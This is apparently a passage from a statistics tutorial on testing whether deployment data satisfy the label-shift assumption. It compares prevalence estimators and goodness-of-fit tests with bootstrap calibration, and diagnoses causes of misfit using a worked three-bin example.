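A *Fisher consistent* estimator returns the true class proportions when it is given the whole population instead of a sample. If the mixture condition holds and the source class distributions are linearly independent, only one set of proportions fits the deployment data, so all estimators that are consistent under the mixture condition converge to it. Their estimates can differ in a finite sample, but the difference shrinks as the source and deployment data grow. If the mixture condition fails, no mixture of the source classes fits the deployment data exactly, and estimators that weight the data differently can converge to different proportions.

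In the running example, the ratio estimator gives a separate estimate for each bin if the means in its formula are the shares of cases in that bin:

| Data used | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| High bin | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Low bin | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Middle bin | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| All three bins, by maximum likelihood | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The estimates from the three bins are not independent, because the shares sum to one and any two estimates determine the third. They also differ in precision. Positives and negatives fall into the middle bin at similar rates, 10 and 20 percent, so with 500 cases from deployment A the middle-bin estimate has a standard error of 0.17. An estimate of −0.10 could easily be due to chance, but −1.00 is much too low to be explained that way.

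This comparison requires consistent estimators, which rules out the raw flag rate. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, lists several suitable ones: the adjusted count at various thresholds, a version of it that uses average probabilities, histogram matching by Hellinger distance, and maximum likelihood. Tasche excluded the unadjusted count and several other distance measures because they are not Fisher consistent.

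Some popular methods compute several estimates but report only a combined value, which hides any disagreement between them. Median Sweep calculates an adjusted count at every threshold and reports the median, according to the documentation of the Python library mlquantify. A variant uses only thresholds where the classifier's true and false positive rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. Deployment B has two usable thresholds, which both pass this filter and give estimates of 0.20 and 0.40, but the reported median would be 0.30. Kloos (2023) proposes Continuous Sweep, which refines the method by using formulas for bias and variance to choose which adjusted counts to combine. This can improve the combined estimate, but a monitoring team should also keep the separate ones.

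The team should also keep these estimates unclipped, because clipping can hide disagreement between them. The code in ISTI-CNR's *threshold optim* clips the adjusted count at each threshold before any later step. Suppose 80 percent of deployment cases fall in the low bin, 14 percent in the middle bin and 6 percent in the high bin. The low bin gives a prevalence of −0.17 and the high bin gives −0.06, but clipping changes both to 0.

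### Testing the disagreement

Any two estimates differ somewhat in a sample, so a test needs the standard error of their difference. The analyst can't work this out from the two separate standard errors, because both estimates use the same cases, but can use a bootstrap instead. In Tasche's version for confidence intervals, the analyst draws new samples with replacement from the source positives, the source negatives and the deployment cases, keeping each group at its original size, and recalculates the estimate. Tasche used 999 rounds. To test for disagreement, the analyst calculates two raw estimates on each set of samples and records the difference. If the middle 95 percent of these differences excludes zero, the estimators disagree by more than sampling error would explain.

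With 500 cases from deployment B and 500 held-out cases of each class, the difference between the high-bin and low-bin estimates has a standard error of about 0.038. The observed difference of 0.20 is more than five times as large. Resampling only the deployment cases would give a standard error of 0.033, which is too small because it ignores the error in the source rates. The underestimate is worse when there are fewer labeled cases.

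Econometricians call this kind of comparison a Hausman specification test. In its classic form, one of the two estimators is the most precise one available if the model is correct. The variance of the difference is then the variance of the less precise estimator minus that of the more precise one, so even a small disagreement can be significant. On deployment B, with 500 cases, flags give 0.20 and maximum likelihood on all three bins gives 0.223. If label shift held at a prevalence of 0.20 and the source rates were exact, the standard errors of these estimates would be 0.0273 and 0.0271. Their difference would have a standard error of only 0.003, because the two estimators use nearly the same information. The gap is therefore smaller than either estimate's standard error but nearly eight times the standard error of the difference. When the source rates are estimated, subtracting the variances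 no longer works, and the analyst should use the bootstrap.

The two estimators must use different information. If matrix inversion and maximum likelihood use only flags, both give 0.20 for deployment B, so their agreement is not evidence for or against label shift. As with the summary, the analyst should choose the pair of estimators in advance.

When prevalence is near zero, maximum likelihood is a poor choice for comparison with the raw adjusted count. The maximum likelihood estimate cannot be negative but the raw adjusted count can, so the two may differ only because the maximum likelihood estimate has reached zero. The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable near zero. Comparing the raw estimates from two bins avoids both problems.

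In Tasche's simulations, the plain adjusted count gave the longest confidence intervals of the methods compared. Histogram matching gave much shorter intervals, but in some settings they contained the true prevalence less often than they should. The simulations used normal distributions and only 100 runs per setting, so the ranking may not carry over to other data.

### When miscalibration causes the disagreement

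Maximum likelihood can disagree with the other estimators even if label shift holds exactly, because it assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose an overconfident classifier in the running example reports probabilities of 0.05, 0.333 and 0.95 for the three bins instead of the correct 0.125, 0.333 and 0.889. On deployment A, maximum likelihood estimates a prevalence of 0.24 from these probabilities, while the estimate from each bin is still 0.20. This gap of 0.04 is larger than the gap of 0.023 that the violation in deployment B causes when the probabilities are correct.

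Garg and colleagues split the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate into sampling error, which shrinks as deployment cases accumulate, and error from miscalibration, which more data do not remove. With enough data, a disagreement test on a miscalibrated classifier will therefore reject label shift even when it holds.

The analyst can find the cause by running the same comparison on held-out source data, reweighted to the estimated prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.20, the reweighted source has the same bin frequencies as deployment A, so the overconfident classifier again gives 0.24 against 0.20. Label shift holds in the reweighted data by construction, so the discrepancy must come from the classifier's probabilities. The reweighting is important because at the source's own prevalence of 0.50, the overconfident probabilities give 0.496, which makes the problem hard to see. Garg and colleagues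 found the same pattern in an example with two normal distributions and a classifier that outputs only two values. The estimate's error was proportional to both the miscalibration and the change in class proportions, so it was zero when the proportions did not change.

The remedy is to recalibrate on held-out data and repeat the comparison. Garg and colleagues used bias-corrected temperature scaling, which rescales the classifier's outputs by a common factor and adds an adjustment for each class. They cite experiments by Alexandari and colleagues in which maximum likelihood did worse than the confusion-matrix estimator without calibration but better with it. QuaPy includes this kind of calibration, but its EM estimator applies it only if the user asks.

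With several classes, the analyst needs to calibrate the probability of every class, not only that of the top prediction. Zhang and colleagues stress that EM needs all of these probabilities to be correct because it averages them in each round. Recalibration has its own sampling error, so the analyst should refit the recalibration in every bootstrap round. If the estimators still disagree after recalibration, and the reweighted source data do not reproduce the disagreement, miscalibration is no longer a good explanation.

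### What a pass means

Under label shift, the weights are feasible and the estimators agree, apart from sampling error, but both can also happen when label shift does not hold. Every estimator in the table gives a prevalence of 0.20 for deployment A. The same bin frequencies would arise at a prevalence of 0.30 if the negatives had not changed and the positives now scored low 30 percent of the time, middle 13 percent and high 57 percent. All the estimators use those frequencies, so they would still give 0.20 when the true prevalence was 0.30.

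The check may also pass because there is too little data to detect a disagreement. With 50 cases from deployment B, the difference of 0.20 between the high-bin and low-bin estimates would be less than two standard errors, even if the source rates were known exactly. A team that reports agreement should therefore also report the standard error of the difference, so readers can judge how large a disagreement the check could have missed.

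## Testing whether reweighted source data match deployment data

A goodness-of-fit test uses the whole distribution of the summary, while comparing two prevalence estimates uses only the part of the data on which the estimates can disagree. The analyst measures how far the deployment cases are from the closest mixture of the source classes, then works out whether chance alone could produce that distance.

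The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Estimate the class weights from the labeled source data and the unlabeled deployment data.
2. Reweight each source case by the weight of its class.
3. Measure the distance between the reweighted source data and the deployment data.
4. Find how large this distance would be, in samples of the same sizes, if the mixture condition held.

Many estimators already include the first three steps, and the distance that remains can serve as the test statistic. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2023) matches the source class proportions instead of the input distributions, which gives one equation per class. Because there are as many equations as weights, the weights can usually satisfy them all exactly, leaving no distance. An analyst who uses this estimator therefore has to measure the distance between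 the reweighted source data and the deployment data separately.

The fourth step is the difficult one because standard critical values no longer apply once the analyst has chosen the weights to make the distance small.

### Distance between cumulative distributions

Vaz and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the prior shift assumption when they published theirs. It uses cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases at or below each value of the summary. Let F₁ and F₀ be these distributions among source positives and source negatives, and F_D the one among deployment cases. The test statistic is

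T = min over q of d(q F₁ + (1 − q) F₀, F_D),

where q runs from 0 to 1 and d is a distance such as the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two curves.

A mixture with prevalence q has 0.70 − 0.60q of its cases in the low bin and 0.90 − 0.70q in the low and middle bins together. The corresponding fractions for deployment B are 0.46 and 0.76. The larger of the two gaps between the mixture and B is smallest at q = 0.29, where both gaps are 0.065.

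Vaz and colleagues find the p-value by simulation:

1. Compute the distance T_obs on the real data.
2. Estimate the prevalence, and use a kernel smoother to estimate the density of the summary in each source class.
3. Draw synthetic source negatives and positives from these densities, as many of each as in the real source data. Draw a synthetic deployment sample of the real size from the mixture with the estimated prevalence.
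4. Compute the distance T_i on the synthetic data, minimizing over q again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for R rounds.

The p-value is the share of synthetic distances at least as large as the real one:

p = (number of rounds with T_i ≥ T_obs) / R.

The published algorithm uses the inequality T_obs ≥ T_i in this formula, but the inequality appears to be reversed. A serious violation makes T_obs larger than almost every T_i, so the published version would give a p-value near 1 when the evidence against label shift is strongest. Analysts often add one to both the count and R so the p-value is never exactly zero.

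The procedure assumes a continuous summary, but with three bins the analyst can simulate directly from the bin frequencies. With 500 deployment cases and source frequencies known exactly, the simulated 5 percent threshold is about 0.017, and B's distance of 0.065 is far above it. B would barely exceed the textbook Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold of 0.061 for 500 cases, which assumes a continuous score and no fitted prevalence.

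Vaz and colleagues tried their test in four simulated scenarios. In all of them, the prevalence is 0.2 in the source and 0.6 in deployment, and the distribution of the positives does not change. The distribution of the negatives depends on a number γ, and weak prior shift holds at only one value of γ.

| Scenario | Source negatives | Positives | Deployment negatives | Weak prior shift holds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
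| Gaussian | N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 0 |
| Exponential | Exp(1) | Exp(5) | Exp(γ) | γ = 1 |
| Gaussian-exponential | N(1, 1) | Exp(1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |
| Beta | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |

At the 5 percent level, the test had the correct false alarm rate when weak prior shift held, even though the prevalence had tripled. Its power was high for most other values of γ, but it dipped again where the changed negatives resemble source positives, as they do at γ = 2 in the Gaussian scenario. (A later section covers such cases.)

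The test can miss a harmful violation even though it has high power at most values of γ. At γ = 1 in the Gaussian scenario, the negatives have moved by one standard deviation, and the closest source mixture has a prevalence of 0.80 instead of the true 0.60. Yet the largest gap between the curves is only 0.04, and random gaps of about that size are common in samples of a few hundred cases.

### A kernel distance without a threshold

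Cumulative distributions are awkward for summaries with many dimensions, such as feature vectors from a neural network. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues suggest a kernel distance instead. A kernel k(a, b) is a function that scores how similar two cases are. With N labeled source cases, n deployment cases, a feature map φ and estimated class weights ŵ, the squared distance is

D² = ‖ (1/N) Σ ŵ(yᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/n) Σ k(φ(x′ⱼ), ·) ‖²,

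where the first sum runs over the source cases and the second over the deployment cases. Multiplying this out gives the average similarity within the reweighted source data, plus the average similarity within the deployment data, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions match, these terms cancel apart from sampling error.

The simplest kernel for the running example equals 1 when two cases fall in the same bin and 0 otherwise. D² is then the sum of the squared differences between bin frequencies. With the flag-based weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the reweighted source frequencies are 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24. Deployment A has the same frequencies, so its D² is 0. Deployment B's frequencies differ by 0.12 in two bins, so its D² is 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.0288.

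Lipton and colleagues say that D² should be "on the same order as the statistical error" if label shift is a good approximation. They refer to kernel two-sample tests but don't give a threshold, a p-value or a procedure for finding either. With 500 cases and exact source frequencies, D² would average 0.00056 if the mixture condition held. B's value is about 52 times as large, so B fails under any reading of the criterion.

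Smaller violations are hard to judge because "the same order" does not specify a cutoff. If it means within a factor of ten, the criterion accepts a difference of 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce in fewer than 2 of 1,000 samples. The analyst also has to allow for the fitted weights when calculating the statistical error. Because these weights make the flag rates match exactly, the average D² is about half the 0.00115 expected if the weights had been known in advance.

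### A chi-squared test of the surplus equations

With binned scores, the analyst can use Pearson's chi-squared statistic as the distance:

X²(q) = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

The expected counts come from the mixture with prevalence q, and the analyst picks the q that makes X² smallest. For 500 cases from deployment B, treating the source frequencies as known, the minimum is near q = 0.21:

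| Bin | Observed | Expected at q = 0.21 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 230 | 287.0 | 11.3 |
| Middle | 150 | 89.5 | 40.9 |
| High | 120 | 123.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 52.3 |

If the mixture condition holds, the minimum follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus equations. Three bins and two classes give one degree of freedom, so the 5 percent threshold is 3.84. A minimum of 52 has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹³. In samples from deployment A, the minimum would average about 1.

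The single surplus equation, 3 × low + high = 11 × middle, gives another way to calculate almost the same number. Suppose each case gets a value of 3 if it scores low, −11 if middle and 1 if high. The average value is zero within each source class, and therefore in every mixture of the classes, but it is −1.68 in deployment B. In a mixture with 20 percent positives, the values have a variance of 27.24, so the average over 500 cases has a variance of 27.24 / 500. Dividing the squared deployment average by this variance gives 500 × 1.68² / 27.24, or about 52.

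When the source frequencies are exact and there is only one surplus equation, the cumulative, kernel and chi-squared distances all measure how far this average is from zero, so correctly calibrated tests based on them give nearly the same p-value. With more bins, the tests can differ in power because each distance gives different weight to the ways a histogram can depart from a mixture.

Econometricians use a more general version, Hansen's J test. It starts from equations that set certain averages to zero, fits the unknown parameters, and measures how far the averages still are from zero, weighting them by the inverse of their estimated covariance. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (Wang, Chan and Ye, 2025) extends the test to causal inference problems with many equations, and compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal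 the number of equations minus the number of parameters.

On deployment B, their form of the statistic is about 35 instead of 52, because it estimates the covariance from the observed frequencies rather than the fitted mixture. Either value leads to a clear rejection. The large-sample approximation is less reliable with many bins and few cases. The theory of Wang and colleagues requires the cube of the number of equations to be small compared with the number of cases, so ten equations need far more than 1,000 cases. They also warn that other errors in the model can cause a rejection, such as poor estimates of background quantities, which for label shift include the source frequencies.

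### Why an ordinary permutation test fails

A permutation test is a common way to calibrate a distance between two samples. The analyst pools the samples, shuffles the cases between them many times, and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. This works when both samples come from the same distribution, because every way of dividing the pooled cases is then equally likely.

Raw source and deployment data do not meet this requirement under label shift, since their class proportions differ. An analyst might therefore draw 500 source cases with probabilities proportional to the estimated class weights, and then run an ordinary permutation test against the 500 deployment cases. The following are approximate false alarm rates in the running example at a prevalence of 0.20, if the analyst fits the weights by minimum chi-squared and tests at a nominal 5 percent:

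| Held-out source cases per class | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 100 | 17% |

Shuffling introduces two opposing errors into the threshold. The analyst fitted the weights to these same deployment cases, which makes the two samples more alike than independent samples would be. Shuffling keeps the weights fixed and so does not reproduce this effect, which makes the threshold too high. The 500 reweighted cases are also copies from a limited source sample and share its random errors. Shuffling treats them as 500 fresh cases, which makes the threshold too low. With 500 source cases per class the two errors happen to cancel, but an analyst cannot count on that.

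### Refitting the weights in every round

A *composite* goodness-of-fit test checks whether data come from some member of a family of distributions when the best member is unknown. The mixture condition is a composite hypothesis whose unknown parameters are the class proportions. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (Key, Gretton and colleagues, 2021) studies these tests for kernel distances and compares two ways of finding the threshold.

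The first is a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the distance by random signs and keeps the fitted parameters fixed. Key and colleagues prove that for the kernel distance above, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, this gives a false alarm rate below the nominal rate. Because the fitted parameters minimize the distance, it is never larger there than at the true parameters. The bootstrap does not account for this reduction, so it sets the threshold too high.

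In the chi-squared test, an analyst who has exact source frequencies but forgets that the prevalence was fitted would use two degrees of freedom and a threshold of 5.99. The false alarm rate would be 1.4 percent instead of 5 percent. For a violation that the correct test detects 80 percent of the time, power would fall to 64 percent.

The second method of Key and colleagues is a parametric bootstrap. Each round draws new data from the fitted model, estimates the parameters again, and recalculates the distance. They prove that the method gives the correct false alarm rate in large samples. In their experiments with normal distributions, it also had much higher power than the wild bootstrap when samples were small. Each round requires a new fit, which takes very little computation for a histogram but can take a lot for a kernel distance on thousands of feature vectors.

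For label shift, each round also needs a new source sample for each class, as in Vaz and colleagues' algorithm. The same procedure gives a threshold for Lipton and colleagues' kernel distance, which lacks one, as long as each round estimates the weights by the same method used on the real data.

The analyst must draw the synthetic deployment cases from the fitted mixture. If the analyst resampled the 500 real cases from deployment B instead, about 30 percent of the cases in each round would score middle. The synthetic data would then contain the violation too, so the observed distance would look normal.

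Skipping the refitting is also risky, because the test may not be conservative. The proof by Key and colleagues requires the weights to minimize the same distance that the analyst tests. Lipton and colleagues take their weights from the confusion matrix and then measure a kernel distance, so the proof does not apply, and the test could reject too often or too rarely.

*Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Brück, Reimoser and Baier, 2025) shows that some bootstraps fail even when they refit the parameters. Resampling the observed data, centering the statistic and refitting the parameters gave a result that converged to the distribution for known parameters. Adding a correction term fixes this. In simulations with a normal distribution, both the corrected test and an earlier wild bootstrap test roughly kept their 5 percent level in one dimension, but only the corrected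 test did so in four.

Their test uses a different distance, one that requires a formula for the density of the data. Analysts rarely have such a formula for images or text, but the maximum mean discrepancy needs only samples. Brück and colleagues also found that power fell as they added dimensions that did not differ between the distributions, which is a reason to keep feature vectors short. They fixed the kernel width in advance because choosing it from the data could change the null distribution. An analyst who chooses the width from the data should repeat that choice in every bootstrap round.

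These results assume that the true parameters are not at the edge of their range. If deployment has no positives, about half of all samples would fit best with a negative prevalence q. In those samples, a test that restricts q to between 0 and 1 sets q = 0, which leaves two degrees of freedom instead of one. In the running example with exact source frequencies, the threshold of 3.84 would then give a false alarm rate of about 10 percent. Letting q go negative in the fit restores the 5 percent rate, and the range check on the raw estimate detects impossible proportions.

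### Error in the source frequencies

The statistic of 52 for deployment B treats the source frequencies as exact. In practice they come from held-out cases, and their error adds to the distance. With 500 deployment cases, the effect is as follows:

| Held-out cases per class | False alarm rate if the analyst ignores source error | Statistic for deployment B with source error included |
|---|---|---|
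| Source frequencies exact | 5% | 52 |
| 500 | 14% | 30 |
| 100 | 37% | 11 |

B still fails clearly in every row. But an analyst who ignores source error will often reject label shift when it holds, and more deployment data make this worse. With 50,000 deployment cases and 500 held-out cases per class, the false alarm rate would be above 80 percent because the test would be detecting random errors in the source frequencies.

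The J test does not automatically remove this problem. Wang and colleagues allow background quantities to be estimated only if small errors in them have no first-order effect on the equations. Errors in the source frequencies do have a first-order effect. At a prevalence of 0.20, an error of one percentage point in the share of negatives that score in the middle bin changes the predicted share in that bin by 0.8 percentage points.

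The solution is to treat the source frequencies as unknowns too. Each of the three samples (source negatives, source positives and deployment cases) has two free bin frequencies, which gives six equations in five unknowns (the four source frequencies and the prevalence). One equation is still surplus, and its variance now includes the source error. The refitting bootstrap gets the same result by drawing new source samples.

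Error in the source frequencies also limits the test's power. Suppose the middle bin has 2 percentage points too many cases and the low bin has 2 points too few. If the source frequencies are known exactly, the test needs about 2,800 deployment cases to detect this 80 percent of the time. If they are estimated from 500 held-out cases per class, power is at most 29 percent, even with unlimited deployment data. Reaching 80 percent would take at least 2,000 held-out cases per class.

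Reusing the training data as source data causes a different error, which does not average out. Lipton and colleagues write that training the classifier and estimating the weights on the same data is more efficient but introduces a small bias that they do not know how to quantify. A small bias may be tolerable in an estimate, but a test with enough data will detect it and reject label shift even when label shift holds.

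For example, suppose the classifier is slightly overfitted, so that training negatives score low, middle and high with frequencies of 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08, and training positives with frequencies of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.84. The correct frequencies are still those in the running example. With 500 cases from deployment A, the overfitting would add only about 1.8 to the chi-squared statistic, on top of the usual random variation. With 5,000 cases it would add about 17.5, and the analyst would reject label shift even though it holds exactly. For the same reason, the analyst should not use the held-out cases for calibration or to choose the bins.

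### Repeated patients and users

All of these calibrations assume that cases are independent. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, points out that work on adapting models to unlabeled data also assumes that the source and deployment samples are independent of each other, which people sometimes overlook. Data from hospitals and online services often violate both assumptions, because the same patient has several scans or the same user writes many messages.

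Suppose the 500 deployment cases are five images from each of 100 patients. If the values (3, −11 or 1) for two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent cases. A test that ignores this correlation has a false alarm rate of 26 percent. Correcting for it reduces the statistic for deployment B from 52 to about 17.

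This correlation arises when images of one patient resemble each other more than other images of the same class do, for example because of an implant or an unusual anatomy. If a patient's images had only their class in common, they would add no correlation to this test, because the values average zero within each class.

If the source frequencies are known, the analyst can correct for repeated patients by summing each patient's values and estimating the variance from these totals. If the source data also contain repeated patients, the bootstrap should draw whole patients rather than single images. Patients who appear in both samples tend to make the samples more alike, which can hide a violation, so the simplest solution is to remove them from one of the samples.

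### Repeated looks over time

A monitoring team that tests new data every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the false alarm rate, but more slowly, to about 19 percent after ten evenly spaced tests. The simplest correction for weekly tests is to divide the 5 percent level by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.001 for each of 52 tests.

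Pooling several weeks does not cause false alarms by itself. If each week is a mixture of the source classes, the pooled data are too, even if prevalence changed between weeks. But pooling dilutes a violation that lasted only one week. Lipton and colleagues mention a similar tradeoff for estimation, where a longer window reduces error but makes the estimate less current.

A test based on betting lets the team check the result after every case. The team starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the next case's bin. The factors must be nonnegative and average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis holds, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

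In the running example, suitable factors are 0.85 for a low score, 1.55 for a middle score and 0.95 for a high score. They average exactly 1 among both source negatives (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 1.55 + 0.10 × 0.95) and source positives (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 1.55 + 0.80 × 0.95). The bet is therefore fair under any prevalence, including one that changes over time. On deployment B, the stake grows by about 4.5 percent per case in the long run and reaches 20 after about 70 cases on average.

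This bet can detect only an excess of middle scores. To detect a shortage too, the team can split the initial stake between this bet and one with the factors reversed. The guarantee also requires exact source frequencies. If the held-out data underestimate how often source cases receive middle scores, the average factor is above 1 even under label shift, and the chance of a false alarm can exceed 5 percent. A small underestimate does not make a false alarm certain, because long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors. At a prevalence of 0.20, the stake would grow in the long run only if the middle bin held about 5 percentage points more cases than the held-out data predict.

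Most published betting tests for label shift do not check whether reweighted source data match deployment data. The test in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* is valid at any model accuracy and with any number of labeled cases, but its version for changed class proportions assumes label shift. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a test for confirming a label-shift correction that needs no preset sample size and has simple formulas when the shift has a Gaussian form. It still recommends estimators that use unlabeled data, such as the one by Lipton and colleagues, for measuring the size of a shift.

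### Very large samples

With enough data, a correctly calibrated test will reject because of violations too small to matter. Suppose the source frequencies are exact, but the middle bin's share of deployment cases is 0.1 percentage points too high and the low bin's share is 0.1 points too low. With a million deployment cases, a typical p-value would be about 0.007. Yet the discrepancy would change the maximum-likelihood estimate of prevalence by only about 0.0002 and would not affect the flag-based estimate.

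The analyst should therefore report the size of the misfit as well as the p-value. A convenient measure is the smallest share of deployment cases that would have to change bins for the data to fit a source mixture. For deployment B, this share is 12 percent. With 500 cases and source frequencies known exactly, a 95 percent confidence interval for the excess in the middle bin runs from about 8 to 16 percentage points.

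The team can set a tolerance before looking at the data, such as 2 percentage points in the middle bin. If the whole interval is beyond the tolerance, the misfit is too large. If the whole interval is within it, the histogram fits well enough, though this limits only the part of a violation that shows up in the histogram. If only part of the interval is within the tolerance, the team needs more data. Even a perfect fit in 500 cases from deployment A is inconclusive, because the interval extends 3.3 points in each direction. The team would need about 1,340 cases to bring it within 2 points.

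## What to conclude when the test rejects

Deployment B fails the goodness-of-fit tests by a wide margin, but the rejection does not show why it fails. The tests assume that the classes look as they did in the source data, that no new class has appeared, that the held-out cases represent their classes, and that cases are independent. A small p-value is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false.

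An earlier table gave two populations that reproduce B exactly, one in which the negatives changed and one in which the positives changed. A third population consists of 62.5 percent source negatives, 22.2 percent source positives and 15.3 percent cases of a new class that always scores in the middle bin. All three produce the same histogram, so the analyst needs to know more about where and when the misfit occurs.

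### Five possible causes

| Cause | Trace it often leaves |
|---|---|
| A new class | Extra cases of a kind that was rare in the source, starting at some date |
| A changed class | Misfit wherever the class occurs, whatever the equipment |
| A shift driven by another variable, such as age | Misfit overall that disappears within each age group |
| A changed sensor or data pipeline | Sudden misfit on one device, at one site or after one software update |
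| An unrepresentative source sample | Misfit from the first day of deployment |

These traces overlap, and two causes can occur together. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives the arrival of COVID-19 as an example of a new class. The omicron variant later changed the symptoms of COVID-19, which was by then an existing class. Either change would make unfamiliar combinations of symptoms common at many hospitals within weeks, and a clinician would have to examine patients to tell which had happened.

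A shift driven by another variable is easy to mistake for a change in the class itself. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, describe a disease that affects 20 percent of people up to age 40 and 40 percent of older people in the source population, but 10 and 50 percent in deployment. If the age groups are equally large, overall prevalence is 30 percent in both populations, but older people make up two thirds of the sick in the source and five sixths in deployment. If symptoms depend on age, their distribution among the sick changes, so label shift fails even though the disease looks the same as before at every age. The analyst can detect this by testing each age group separately, which requires held-out cases of each class in each group.

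Equipment and laboratory procedures can change the measurements for every class at once. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, studied blood-cell measurements from seven laboratories. They considered label shift a reasonable assumption for samples from the same laboratory but warned of large differences between laboratories, so they never used one laboratory's data as the source for another's.

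To check for an unrepresentative source sample, the analyst can run the test on unlabeled cases from the sites and period in which the source data were collected. If the test rejects there too, the original rejection can be explained without any change since then. Random labeling errors in the source are harder to find this way. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) gives an example from nuclear physics, where a sample of one type of particle always contains some of the others. With two classes, such errors make each source class a mixture of the true classes. The surplus equations still hold, but the prevalence estimate is biased. The only visible sign may be an estimated proportion below 0 or above 1, which can occur when the deployment data contain a larger share of one true class than either source class does.

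### The share that no mixture can explain

One measure of the size of the failure is the smallest share of deployment cases that has to come from outside the source classes. To find it, the analyst scales each source class-conditional distribution by an amount a(y) and fits as much total mass as possible under the deployment distribution:

maximize Σ a(y)

subject to Σ a(y) p(g = j | y) ≤ q(g = j) for every bin j, and a(y) ≥ 0 for every class y.

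This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many classes and bins. One minus the maximum is the *unexplained share*. For deployment B, with a₀ for negatives and a₁ for positives, the constraints are

0.70 a₀ + 0.10 a₁ ≤ 0.46

0.20 a₀ + 0.10 a₁ ≤ 0.30

0.10 a₀ + 0.80 a₁ ≤ 0.24

The low and high bins limit the fit, and the solution is a₀ = 0.625 and a₁ = 0.222.

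| Bin | Deployment B | Fits under B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0.153 |
| High | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.153 |

So 84.7 percent of B fits, and the 15.3 percent that does not is all in the middle bin. That 15.3 percent is the share of cases that would have to be removed, while the previous section's 12 percent was the share that would have to change bins. The earlier figure is smaller because moving a case out of the middle bin also fills a gap in another bin.

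Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay (1994) introduced the same idea for contingency tables, defining it as the fraction of a population that lies outside a statistical model. Liu and Lindsay (2009) describe it as the smallest weight of an unspecified component that must be added to the model. In machine learning, *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (2016) defines a version for several known distributions and calls what is left over the residue.

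Writing the explained share as an average makes its sampling error easy to calculate. Suppose each case gets a value of 14/11 if it scores low, 0 if middle and 12/11 if high. These values average 1 in both source classes and are never negative, so the deployment average is at least the share of cases that come from the source classes. In B the average is 0.847. With 500 cases, source frequencies known exactly and values fixed in advance, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the unexplained share runs from about 10 to 20 percent.

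If the analyst instead solves the linear program on the sample, chance alone produces some unexplained cases. In samples of 500 from deployment A, the estimated unexplained share would average about 4 percent even though the true share is zero. About one sample in 20 would give more than 13 percent, usually because the middle bin happened to have too few cases. The unexplained share is therefore useful for estimating how large a misfit is, but it is a poor substitute for the test.

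### Why 15.3 percent is a lower bound

The linear program attributes as many cases as possible to the source classes, but the true number may be much lower. If only half that many of B's cases came from the source classes, the other 57.6 percent could belong to a new class that scores low 40 percent of the time, middle 39 percent and high 21 percent, and the histogram would be the same. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that scaling down the shares of all known classes by the same factor and assigning the remaining cases to the new class can leave the deployment distribution unchanged.

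The unexplained share also understates how many cases belong to a changed class. In the population where the negatives changed, they make up 80 percent of cases, and all of them come from a new distribution. That distribution mostly overlaps with the old one, so the unexplained share is only 15.3 percent.

A coarser summary can lower the share further. For B, the share is zero when the summary uses only flags. Splitting bins either raises the share or leaves it unchanged, apart from sampling error.

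### Finding and inspecting the unexplained cases

The analyst can use the leftover mass to choose which cases to inspect first. In B, the source classes can account for at most 0.147 of the 0.300 in the middle bin, so at least half of the cases there come from somewhere else. A random sample of 20 middle-scoring cases would include about ten or more of these. The score does not identify them, so reviewers should compare the sample with middle-scoring source cases, preferably without knowing which cases come from the source data. They may notice a new kind of image, a missing field or a run of duplicates.

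The analyst should then repeat the calculation by site, device and period. Suppose half of B's cases come from an old scanner and half from a new one:

| Group | Low | Middle | High | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0% |
| New scanner | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 30.5% |
| Both (deployment B) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 15.3% |

This pattern points to the new scanner, although the hospital may also have used it for different patients. Comparing patients who had scans on both machines would help separate the two explanations.

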